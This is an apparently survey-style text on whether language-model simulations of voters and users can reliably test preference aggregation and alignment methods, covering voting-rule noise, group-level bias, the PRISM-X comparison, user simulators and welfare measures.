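A simulator is more likely to put two options in the wrong order if a person ranks them side by side than if the person ranks them far apart. Kahng, Lee and colleagues examined the consequences in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), while helping a non-profit decide which organisation should receive each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 comparisons, from which a model learned to predict each person's ranking of hundreds of organisations. It predicted about 90% of pairwise comparisons correctly. A voting rule then combined the predicted rankings.

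To find out which rules would give the same result on the true rankings, they treated each prediction as a noisy copy of that person's own ranking, drawn from a Mallows model. The options in first and k-th place keep their order with probability

k / (1 − φᵏ) − (k − 1) / (1 − φᵏ⁻¹)

where φ is the noise, between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.5, neighbours keep their order 66.7% of the time, and the first and fifth options 89.5% of the time.

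Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda count withstands this noise. If two options' average scores differ by enough, the chance that the noise reverses them falls exponentially with the number of voters. Rules that follow pairwise majorities, including Copeland's, Kemeny's and Schulze's, have no such guarantee. Even when every majority is large, the noise can be very likely to reverse one of them.

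For example, suppose that 55% of voters rank X first and Y second out of five options. The other 45% rank Y first and X last, and everyone agrees on the order of the remaining three. X is the Condorcet winner. With φ at 0.5, however, the simulated share preferring X to Y is

0.55 × 0.667 + 0.45 × 0.105 = 0.414

X loses its majority because its supporters rank Y just behind it, where mistakes are common. Borda is robust to this noise, in that it ranks Y first either way, but that doesn't show that Y is the right choice. On the true ballots, Copeland chooses X, the Condorcet winner, while Borda chooses Y. On the simulated ballots both choose Y, so a researcher comparing the two rules would see no difference.

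The case against majority rules depends on the noise model and the measure of success. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) assumes that voters are most likely to misorder candidates they value almost equally. Under that assumption, the worst-case loss of average utility does not grow with the number of candidates for either Borda or Copeland.

### The same mistake about a whole group

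Kahng and colleagues assume that errors about different voters are independent. When one language model simulates every voter, it can make the same mistake about everyone who shares a trait. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, looked for such mistakes in simulations of the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B the profiles of between 1,978 and 5,141 survey respondents per election and asked how each person had voted.

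Both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly in 2020, and their predicted overall Democratic shares were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. Errors for particular groups were much larger. The table shows by how many points Claude overstated (+) or understated (−) the Democratic share.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
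| At most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| All voters (size of error only) | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

In 2016, the errors about men and women cancelled almost perfectly in the total, but the simulated gap between the sexes was far too wide. Over the three elections, the simulated gap was about three times the real one.

Asking the model again doesn't help, because Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents. Taking a majority over runs can add an error. If a model gives a Democratic vote in 60% of runs for every member of a group that is 60% Democratic, each run gets the group's share about right, but the majority over runs gives every member a Democratic vote.

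Changing the profile had a larger effect. When Qi and colleagues left out gender, Claude's simulated gender gap in 2020 fell from 3.6 times the real gap to 1.3 times, with no significant loss of accuracy. When they left out race, Claude's Democratic share for Black voters went from within a point of the true share to 18.5 points too low. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial community raised the error for Native American voters from 12.4 points to 25.8, although that group had only 89 members.

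### Why worst-off measures suffer most

Errors about groups matter most to methods that look at groups separately. Suppose that a population has a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, with these rates of approval for two responses:

| Response | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 45% | 69% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 59% |

A method that maximises average approval picks A. One that maximises the approval of the worst-off group picks B, whose lowest figure is 55%. Suppose a simulator overstates the minority's approval of A by 12 points and gets everything else right. A's average rises by only 2.4 points, and the first method still picks A. But A's lowest figure is now 57%, so the second method picks A as well. In the simulation, protecting the minority would appear to make no difference, when it actually changes the choice from A to B.

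Random errors don't cancel in a minimum either. Suppose ten groups are all 60% satisfied and a testbed draws 50 simulated people from each. Even if every simulated person is accurate, the lowest of the ten figures will average about 49%, because it comes from the sample that happened to include the fewest satisfied people. Researchers who use simulated groups to test methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists among the approaches to diverse preferences, therefore need to check the error for each group as well as the total.

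### Fifty thousand personas

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared individual and collective agreement using more than 50,000 voting personas in 363 simulated elections. These simulations combine different models, profiles, ballot formats and aggregation rules, but they draw on only three US presidential elections and a participatory-budgeting campaign in Aarau, Switzerland, so they are far from 363 independent tests.

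Residents of Aarau decided how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs on local projects. A survey before the vote asked 3,314 people about five hypothetical projects. In the vote, 1,703 people each distributed ten points among 33 projects, and 505 of them had supplied enough information for a persona. A persona could include the person's demographics, political interests and the kinds of project they said they supported. The researchers used six language models, from GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1, and a conventional neural network for comparison.

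| Vote | Options | Agreement on individual ballots |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau, survey | 5 | 28% |
| Aarau, actual vote | 33 | 5.68% |

Three rules were used to combine the Aarau ballots. The greedy rule funds projects from most votes to fewest until the money runs out. Equal shares divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Phragmén's rule, like equal shares, aims for proportional representation.

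Collective agreement was much higher than individual agreement. It averaged 69.9% under the two proportional rules, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares funds more projects, which could inflate its score. Majumdar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only as many of its most popular winners as the greedy rule selected. The advantage fell to 22.8% but remained statistically significant. They conclude that fair voting rules are resilient to the biases and inconsistencies of language models.

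They also tested mixed electorates, in which simulated voters replaced people likely to abstain. Of the 252 voters, 126 had low political engagement. Under equal shares, 94 stand-ins for these people recovered up to 50% more of the agreement lost through abstention than stand-ins for randomly chosen voters did. This suggests that simulation can help fill gaps in a real electorate, but a testbed usually has no real ballots to combine with the simulated ones.

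### What the agreement score measures

The score is the share of pairwise preferences on a person's ballot that also appear on the simulated ballot. If a person ranks three projects P1, P2, P3 and the persona ranks them P1, P3, P2, they agree on two of the three pairs, so the score is 67%. On an approval ballot, each approved project is preferred to each unapproved one, and ties don't count.

This makes the low individual figures hard to interpret. A ballot that approves three of 33 projects at random has an 8.5% chance (3/33 × 30/32) of including any given preference a person has between two projects. For a ballot that approves two of five, the chance is 30%. Both Aarau results are therefore close to what random approval ballots would score. The comparison is rough because the reported averages mix ballot formats, but it gives little sign that the personas predicted what individual residents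 wanted. The US figure is well above the 50% that guessing would give.

To measure collective agreement, the researchers applied the same score to winners and losers. Chance affects this score too, by an amount that depends on the number of winners. Two random sets of 16 winners out of 33 would score about 26%, compared with 15% for two sets of six.

Cost still affects which projects win when the number of winners is limited. With 505 voters, equal shares gives each person about 99 francs, so a project costing 500 francs can win with six supporters, while one costing 25,000 needs at least 253. If everyone backed three projects at random, a typical project would have about 46 supporters with 4,500 francs between them. Under the basic version of the rule, projects costing 10,000 francs or more would be unlikely to win, and many of the cheap ones would win. At least 20 of the 33 projects cost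 less than 4,500 francs, so two unrelated sets of random ballots could elect many of the same projects.

Majumdar and colleagues urge caution in comparing the stability of the rules, explaining that cheap projects need very little support and tend to win regardless of who votes. When they removed 80% of the real voters at random, equal shares still kept about 83% of its original winners. When they removed half, an average of 1.9 winners changed under equal shares and 3.6 under the greedy rule.

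High agreement on winners may therefore reflect the rule more than the accuracy of the simulated voters. A rule that always funded the cheapest projects would produce 100% agreement with any simulator, because it ignores the ballots. Running each rule on random ballots would show how much of the 69.9% agreement is due to the personas.

The personas were also less consistent than people across ballot formats. GPT-4o Mini's choices agreed across formats 74.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% for people. But the researchers derived people's single-choice and approval ballots in the actual vote from their ten-point ballots, which guarantees much of the human consistency.

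### Too many identical voters

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, used the votes of 180 students on 24 projects in Zurich. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 cast 180 ballots each, with and without profiles based on what the students had said about districts, topics and costs. The table shows results for ballots with exactly five projects. Overlap is the number of projects on both the student's and the simulated ballot, divided by the number on at least one of them. Rank agreement (Kendall's tau) compares the collective rankings of all 24 projects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

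| Simulated voters | Individual overlap | Collective rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 with profiles | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 with profiles | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Random ballots would have an overlap of about 0.13, so GPT-4 without profiles hardly did better than chance on individual ballots. It still recovered part of the collective order. With profiles, it put about 77% of project pairs in the right order. Some individual errors therefore cancelled, but a substantial part of the error remained.

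One reason is that GPT-4's errors were in the same direction. Without profiles, it strongly favoured transport, especially cycling, apparently because it stereotyped what university students want. Adding profiles reduced this bias but introduced another, because the personas voted for their own district and favourite topics more than the students did. Raising the temperature setting from 1 to 1.5, which makes the output more random, increased the average difference between GPT-4's ballots from 0.44 to 0.67, but rank agreement fell from 0.39 to 0.37.

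An identity for averages shows why variety matters:

(group average − target)² = average of (individual − target)² − average of (individual − group average)²

If the target is 50 and two simulated people both answer 60, each is wrong by 10, and so is their average. If they answer 40 and 60, each is still wrong by 10, but their average is exactly right. For a given level of individual error, the average is more accurate when the answers vary more. Random noise makes answers vary, but it usually increases individual error too, so adding noise alone doesn't bring this benefit.

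In *CrowdLLM*, Lin, Tian and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for simulated populations and try to add useful variety to the simulated answers. An unmodified language model gives a common answer to each question. A small generative network, trained on real people's answers, then adjusts that answer to fit each simulated person's profile.

CrowdLLM was trained on 80% of the students in the Zurich votes and tested on predicting the vote counts of the rest. Its average error per project was 4 votes, compared with 5 for random voting and 10 for a language model with personas. Persona prompting did worse than random voting because it concentrated votes on a few projects. CrowdLLM was only slightly better than random voting, even though it had seen other students vote on the same projects. A testbed for alignment must often simulate reactions to new responses. On Amazon beauty products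 that were not in its training data, CrowdLLM's average error was 0.21, compared with 0.87 for personas, so it can generalise to new items in at least some settings.

The benefit also depended on the aggregation method. The table shows average errors in predicting how offensive people found a set of texts. The Dawid-Skene method estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

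| Aggregation method | Personas | CrowdLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Lin and colleagues' CrowdLLM produced a population that was more realistic for the mean and the majority vote but less so for Dawid-Skene, which also uses patterns in who agrees with whom. A testbed that compared the three methods on this population would put Dawid-Skene at a disadvantage.

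### Predicting the average directly

Researchers who need only a group's average can ask a model to estimate it directly. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that this is easier than simulating individuals. They used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of a target group, and asked models questions such as what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. For women's judgements, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings.

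The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a few yes-or-no ratings give a poor estimate of opinion in a divided group. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, the average of five women's ratings will typically be off by about 20 points, so a model with a noticeable bias can still be as accurate.

Amin and colleagues break down the expected squared error of an average of k estimates as

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

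where V is the variance of a single estimate and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Suppose that each estimate has a typical random error of 20 points and that the errors have a correlation of 0.25. Even with no bias and an unlimited number of estimates, an error of 10 points remains. The same limit applies to personas played by one model: if their errors are correlated, 50,000 of them may be little better than 500.

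Direct estimates could supply the pairwise shares used in Borda and Copeland and the group averages used in worst-off measures, but Amin and colleagues expect models to be least reliable for small, highly specific or under-represented groups. People still did better than the models on a test of sensitivity to differences between groups rather than general skill at rating comments.

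## Whether simulated users rank alignment methods as people do

Errors about individuals cancel out under some methods but not others, so simulated users have to be tested on the methods themselves. AlpacaFarm did this and found a correlation of 0.98, but only for training methods that shared one aggregation rule. *PRISM-X* (2026) is a closer test. In it, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues compared a model tuned on everyone's pooled preferences with one tuned to each individual. They had people judge both, then repeated the experiment with a simulated counterpart of each person.

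### The same people, two years later

The original PRISM data date from late 2023. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, completed a survey about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then talked to a selection of 21 language models. After each opening message, a participant saw up to four responses, rated them on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the highest-rated model.

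In September 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, came back. Their stated wishes had changed little, and 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 still described their preferences. Kirk and colleagues had prepared four models for them to judge:

- *Generic*: Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as its developer released it.
- *Pooled tuning*: the same model, trained on all the PRISM participants' choices together.
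- *Individual tuning*: the same model, trained on the same choices but told who had made each one.
- *Prompted*: an untuned Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, whose instructions included either the participant's demographics alone or these plus a summary of their preferences.

Both tuned models rely on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model first. The reward is implicit:

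implied reward of response y = β × ln(probability of y under the tuned model / probability of y under the starting model)

Here β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Training fits the implied rewards to the choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Pooled tuning ignores who made each choice, so it is a standard kind of aggregation method.

Individual tuning gives each participant ten learned vectors, which the model reads before the prompt. Like the ideal points in *PAL*, these are weighted mixtures of components that all participants share. The training loss is

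α × loss with the participant's own vectors + (1 − α) × loss with a generic set of vectors

so the model learns common preferences alongside personal ones.

Each participant completed four sessions: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each session they wrote an opening message, chose the best of the four models' responses, talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them. Labels such as "Model A" hid the models' identities, and their positions on the screen were random.

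### What people preferred

Each score in the table estimates the chance that a participant ranks that model first. The scores come from a Plackett-Luce model fitted to the full rankings.

| Model | Chosen after one response | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Score | Average length of first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | 0.31 | 355 characters |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | 0.30 | 355 characters |
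| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0.22 | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | 0.17 | 262 characters |

(The length for the tuned models is an average over both.)

Pooled tuning brought most of the benefit. Participants ranked the individually tuned model above the pooled one only 51% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 53%. Individual tuning had a small but statistically significant lead of 1.5 points in the ratings. This fits the finding by Eldagla and colleagues that a shared direction explains nearly everything a model can learn from such data. Kirk and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that people returned to the subjects they had raised in 2023 and the pooled model had already learned what people who ask about those subjects tend to like.

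Length accounts for much of the tuned models' success. Every extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Before adjustment for length, the odds of being ranked first were 1.7 times the generic model's for individual tuning and 1.6 times for pooled tuning. After adjustment, they were 1.19 times the generic model's for both.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

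GPT-4o simulated each participant using a profile of the person's demographics, their description of their values and what they had written about how AI should behave. In the easier simulation, GPT-4o read the transcripts of the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the harder one, it received the same instructions as the participant, held its own conversations with the models and then ranked the models. The comparison covers 1,855 sessions by 497 participants and excludes sessions in which a model failed to respond to the human.

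GPT-4o's simulated scores for the four models correlated with the human scores at 0.99 when it read the human transcripts and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. It ranked all four models in the same order as people did when it held its own conversations, but it ranked pooled tuning above individual tuning when it read the human transcripts.

Predictions of individual rankings were much worse. Four models make six pairs, and Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six.

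| Prediction of a participant's ranking | Average Kendall's tau | Favourite model right |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The average human order, for everyone | about 0.18 | about 31% |
| GPT-4o, human transcripts | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The third row is a baseline that ignores people's profiles and gives everyone the average ranking, calculated from how often people ranked each model above each other one. It is a demanding baseline because it uses the human results that a simulation is meant to predict. Even so, the comparison shows that GPT-4o's predictions captured little about particular people. Using its own conversations, GPT-4o ordered about 56% of pairs correctly, fewer than the baseline. Using the human transcripts, it did only slightly better than the baseline on pairs, but clearly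 better at predicting each person's favourite.

The last row shows how consistent people were with themselves. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person gave in the same session. They treat the result as a ceiling, since we can't expect a simulator to agree with people much more than they agree with themselves. This ceiling may be too high, because the two answers came minutes apart and people asked again weeks later would probably be less consistent. It could also be too low, because both answers contain slips, so a perfect model of someone's taste could match their ranking better than their own ratings do.

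Individual predictions can be poor in other settings too. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language-model judges were no better at predicting whether users were satisfied with personalised research reports than a baseline that always gave the most common answer.

### How a correlation of 0.99 can hide a reversal

The errors about individuals largely cancelled in the four average scores. But the correlation makes the agreement look closer than it is, because it depends mostly on the large gaps between methods. If a simulation reproduced the human scores perfectly except that it swapped two of them, the correlation would be

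r = 1 − (gap between the two scores)² / (sum of squared distances of all four scores from their mean)

For the human scores, the denominator is 0.0134. Individual and pooled tuning have scores 0.01 apart, so swapping them would leave a correlation of 0.99. Pooled tuning and the generic model have scores 0.08 apart, so swapping them would reduce the correlation to 0.52. A correlation near one therefore rules out a reversal of two methods with very different scores, but not of two with similar scores.

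The simulated scores typically differed from the human ones by about 0.010 when GPT-4o read the transcripts and by 0.012 when it held its own conversations. These errors are very small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but they are as large as the gap between the two tuned models, so ranking those two correctly would have involved a good deal of luck.

The human order of those two is also uncertain. To distinguish a true preference of 51% from an even split, researchers would need about 9,600 independent comparisons, five times as many as the matched sessions provide. The simulation is therefore better described as unable to resolve the comparison than as wrong about it. A third simulation, in which GPT-4o continued from the participant's real opening message, made a clearer mistake. Its correlation was still 0.95, but it ranked the prompted model above the generic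 one, which people preferred 57% of the time.

A judge that scored responses only by length would also have agreed closely with people, because the average lengths of the first responses in the earlier table correlate with the human scores at 0.99. GPT-4o also favoured specific and sycophantic responses about as much as people did, so it didn't judge by length alone. But with only four methods to rank, a simulator that shares one strong human bias can get the broad order right without representing any individual's preferences.

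Close comparisons matter most when a developer chooses between aggregation methods. Rival methods usually start from the same model and learn from the same judgements, so they are likely to differ much less than a tuned model differs from an untuned one. For example, the rules that always elect the Condorcet winner were almost tied on the German survey that Green-Armytage and colleagues used. Ranking two nearly tied methods in the wrong order can do harm if their averages match only because one group gains what another loses, and the four overall scores in *PRISM-X* can't show whether that is so.

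### Position, topics and tone

GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the order in which it saw the models, despite instructions not to let the order influence them. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of sessions and the last in 7.2%. When it ranked the models from the human transcripts, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. An unbiased judge would choose the model in each position as best 25% of the time, and people came close, with shares between 23.2% and 28.6%.

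Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias did not favour any model on average, but it did make individual rankings less accurate. With a fixed order, it could easily have decided the result, because the difference of 38 percentage points between first and last position is far larger than the 14 points between the best and worst models in people's first choices. Chooi and colleagues found that their simulated voters were similarly sensitive to order. Asking for each ranking several times in different orders would help, but it would cost more.

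The simulated users also chose different topics from the human users, favouring general policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only the human users raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, British immigration, or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. A study of aggregation that relies on simulated users therefore misses some of the subjects on which people disagree most. The simulated conversations were also much more alike, especially on emotional wellbeing.

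A language model scored the users' messages on several traits from 1 to 10. Simulated users were more sycophantic towards the assistant than people were (3.4 against 1.2) and much less natural in style (2.3 against 7.3). They also tended to recite their profiles. In response, the same four assistant models gave more specific, more opinionated and more sycophantic answers to simulated users than to people, so the two groups were judging somewhat different behaviour.

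These differences can grow during a conversation. When a person became more sycophantic, the assistant tended to do the same in its next message, and the reverse was also true. But the assistant became slightly less sycophantic when a simulated user became more so. A simulation could therefore miss a harmful pattern that appears only after several exchanges, even if it judged every finished transcript correctly.

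### An old simulator and a single pooled method

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. Kirk and colleagues also used a simple persona prompt, and they say their results show the limits of a common but relatively naive approach, not of simulation in general. The models they tested were small, and they expect personalised prompting to work better with the strongest models.

More importantly, the experiment tested personalisation and did not compare aggregation rules. Only one of its four models, the pooled one, was built by aggregating people's preferences. A direct test would tune one model on pooled choices in the usual way, another on majority verdicts and perhaps a third to protect the worst-off group, then have people and their simulated counterparts rank all three.

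Researchers could run a smaller test on the existing data by applying voting rules to the human and simulated rankings and comparing the winners. Every human and simulated participant ranked the same four models, and Kirk and colleagues are releasing the paired data. However, two models are almost tied at the top, so the test would mostly measure how each rule handles a close race.

### Simulators trained on real users

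Newer simulators learn from records of real conversations instead of relying on a written profile. Some are language models fine-tuned on the messages that users sent to chatbots. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a model to infer what a user is thinking or feeling as well as what they will write. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tests simulators on 4,000 held-out conversations by checking whether they criticise the assistant when the real user did. This check addresses a weakness of the simulated users in PRISM-X, which were too agreeable.

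Most of this work measures how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and progress is uneven. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), evolved persona descriptions raised the overlap between simulated and human behaviour from 56% to 79%. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap in behaviour between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators with different strengths was a first step towards narrowing it.

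Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. Their index averages six measures of similarity to people. These cover how users write, share information, seek clarification and react to errors, how often the customer-service agent succeeds with them, and how they rate the agent. People scored 92.7 out of 100 against other people, while the best simulator, a prompted general-purpose model, scored 76.0. The four specially trained simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2, partly because these small models were poor at following their role instructions. More capable models did not reliably resemble people more closely.

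The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, depending on the simulator. The simulators tended to be more cooperative than people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks from the same benchmark with people in four countries. Switching the model that played the customer changed success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were also poorer substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English than for other speakers. Because these errors vary by task and speaker, they may favour methods that suit particular tasks or speakers.

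Neither study shows whether simulators rank different agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues used only one agent in their human study. They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking holds.

### A trained simulator and 283 people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used both people and simulated users to compare assistants. They trained copies of a small assistant by having them talk to different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of three assistants and chose between their responses at every turn.

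The researchers also tested the assistants with simulated users, and language-model judges scored these conversations out of 100. The last column of the table shows the scores with a second fine-tuned user, which was built from different conversations and not used to train any of the assistants.

| Comparison | People preferring the first | First assistant's lead, role-played user | First assistant's lead, fine-tuned user |
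|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 20.0 points | 11.9 points |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 0.2 points | 9.8 points |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 20.2 points | 21.7 points |

Tests with the role-played user were misleading in the first two rows. In the first row, they showed a large gain, but people noticed none. In the second, they showed almost no difference, although people had a clear preference. Tests with the fine-tuned user did show the difference in the second row, so training on real messages helped. But they also showed a gain of nearly 12 points in the first row.

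Part of that false gain may come from the judges, because the same two models supplied the reward during training and the assistants may have learned to write responses that those models score highly. The comparison is also inexact, since the people did only writing tasks while the simulated conversations covered many subjects. Still, the fine-tuned user identified the best assistant, but it exaggerated the value of the second-best. A developer could rely on it to choose the best assistant here, but not to decide whether a method improves an assistant enough to be worth using.

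A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. When the fine-tuned simulator had 32 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, the resulting assistant's win rate over the untrained one rose from 68% to 75% on a benchmark of real requests. Replacing the role-playing simulator with a newer, larger model brought no significant gain. Stronger language models may therefore not solve the problem without human data.

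### Detailed profiles and missing disagreement

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, tested prompted simulators on a wider range of assistants. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models for mathematics tutoring or writing documents, then had GPT-4o play the users and rate the assistants. They compared average ratings for 27 combinations of assistant and task type. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. With detailed profiles of how each person wrote and what they knew or wanted, the correlation rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

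A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a human one. However, the researchers extracted the profiles from the same conversations they were trying to reproduce, and a developer testing a new method on new users would not have that information. GPT-4o did better when it rated the real conversations instead of simulating users, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.89. PRISM-X found the same pattern.

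The study closest to the problem of aggregation, *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025), gives the least encouraging result. It compared five methods of predicting how annotators would label offensive text. Some methods used each annotator's identity, while one used only the text. On tweets about Brexit labelled by six people, the best method used identities and scored 77.6 out of 100, against 68.6 for the text-only method. When Llama 2 played six personas and labelled the same tweets, the text-only method came first with 72.2, and the method that had done best on human labels came fourth with 69.4. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the five methods was −0.6.

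The likely reason is that the personas disagreed too little. The six people scored 0.35 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The personas scored between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. If annotators mostly agree, information about who they are does little to improve a method.

This simulator was small and old, and the ranking of methods changed less on a second dataset, where people agreed more. But the simulated users in PRISM-X were also too alike, and a comparison between pooled and individual methods depends directly on how much people differ.

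## Whether welfare claims can be tested when utilities are not observed

Simulated annotators may disagree too little, but researchers know how much each one values every response, which nobody knows for real annotators. A welfare claim is about average utility, for example that a method gives users 90% of the utility they could have had. Rankings and pairwise choices show which response a person prefers but not how strongly, so they aren't enough to test such a claim. With the reward mixtures in PersonalLLM or the voters in a spatial model, a researcher can look up everyone's utility, find the response with the highest average and compute exactly how far each method falls short. This is the best argument for synthetic data, because even a very large collection of human rankings would not contain these utilities.

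Average utility is a contestable aim. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues assume that people have utilities even if a voting rule has no access to them, and that the rule should maximise the sum of those utilities. They add that this view does not suit every collective decision, and name recommender systems, web search and product design as new uses for voting methods.

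### One set of ballots, two welfare winners

Researchers know the utilities of simulated people only because they chose them. In the example of five annotators on a line, responses A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 3. Three annotators are at 0 and two are at 1.6. The table shows the annotators' utilities added up in three ways. In the last row, each person's favourite response counts as 1, their least favourite counts as 0, and the other falls in between in proportion to distance.

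| Utility | A | B | C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus distance | −3.2 | −4.2 | −11.8 | A |
| Minus squared distance | −5.12 | −3.72 | −30.92 | B |
| Minus distance, rescaled from 0 to 1 for each person | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | B |

The ballots are identical in all three rows. Majority rule picks A and the Borda count picks B, so which method appears right depends on the assumed utility. Squaring the distance gives more weight to the two annotators who are far from A. If utility is minus distance raised to some power, the best response changes from A to B at a power of about 1.45. A researcher could not determine from any ranking whether the power for real people is above or below that value.

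The last row still uses distance as the measure and changes only how one person's utility compares with another's. The furthest response is 3 away for annotators at 0, but only 1.6 away for those at 1.6. Rescaling treats both groups' worst outcomes as equally bad, so the dislike of A among annotators at 1.6 counts for more.

### When the utility function matters in a spatial model

Merrill used spatial models to study which voting rules elect candidates with high total utility. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit returned to this question in 2024 in *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited*. Holliday's *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) cites their work to support the claim that Condorcet methods can elect candidates who are highly representative of the electorate. *On the performance of voting systems in spatial voting simulations* scored rules by whether they chose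 the candidate who minimised voters' total disutility, with up to 15 candidates. Condorcet methods did better overall than the more widely used rules under every distribution of voters and candidates tested.

Depending on the shape of the electorate, the choice of utility function can change such results substantially or hardly at all. In a large, round cloud of voters, the candidate nearest the centre is the Condorcet winner and also has the highest average utility, whether utility falls with distance or with squared distance. A testbed with this electorate will therefore favour Condorcet methods under any utility function of this kind, so trying several of them would not really test the conclusion.

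The functions can favour different candidates when voters' ideal points are skewed to one side. With squared distances, the best candidate is the one nearest the average ideal point. On a line, the point with the smallest total distance is the median, and the Condorcet winner is the candidate the median voter prefers. The five annotators' median is 0, which is A's position, but their average is 0.64, which is closer to B. Squared distance therefore favours B, Borda's choice, because the minority is all on one side.

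The number of dimensions can also change which rule yields the most welfare. In simulations by Green-Armytage and colleagues, Condorcet methods beat every positional rule in one dimension, but a positional rule did best in eight. A claim that one family of rules yields more welfare is therefore incomplete without the utility function, the number of dimensions and the shape of the electorate.

### How noisy choices reveal strength of preference

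Another approach is to calculate the most welfare a method could lose on any population. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 5 means that some population would get only a fifth of the average utility it could have had. Researchers don't have to invent a particular population to calculate distortion, but they do have to assume how people's choices depend on their utilities.

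*Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that

P(user prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [utility of x − utility of y]))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to each person separately. The number β is the same for everyone and sets how reliably choices follow utility. At β = 5, a user picks the better response 62% of the time if the utility gap is 0.1 and over 99% of the time if it is 1.

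People's mistakes help distinguish slight preferences from intense ones, because people make more mistakes when they care less. If choices always followed utility, the two would look the same. Under that older assumption, the worst-case loss of welfare grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even for rules that randomise. With Bradley-Terry choices, the Borda count and maximal lotteries both keep the worst-case loss within limits that depend on β and not on the number of options.

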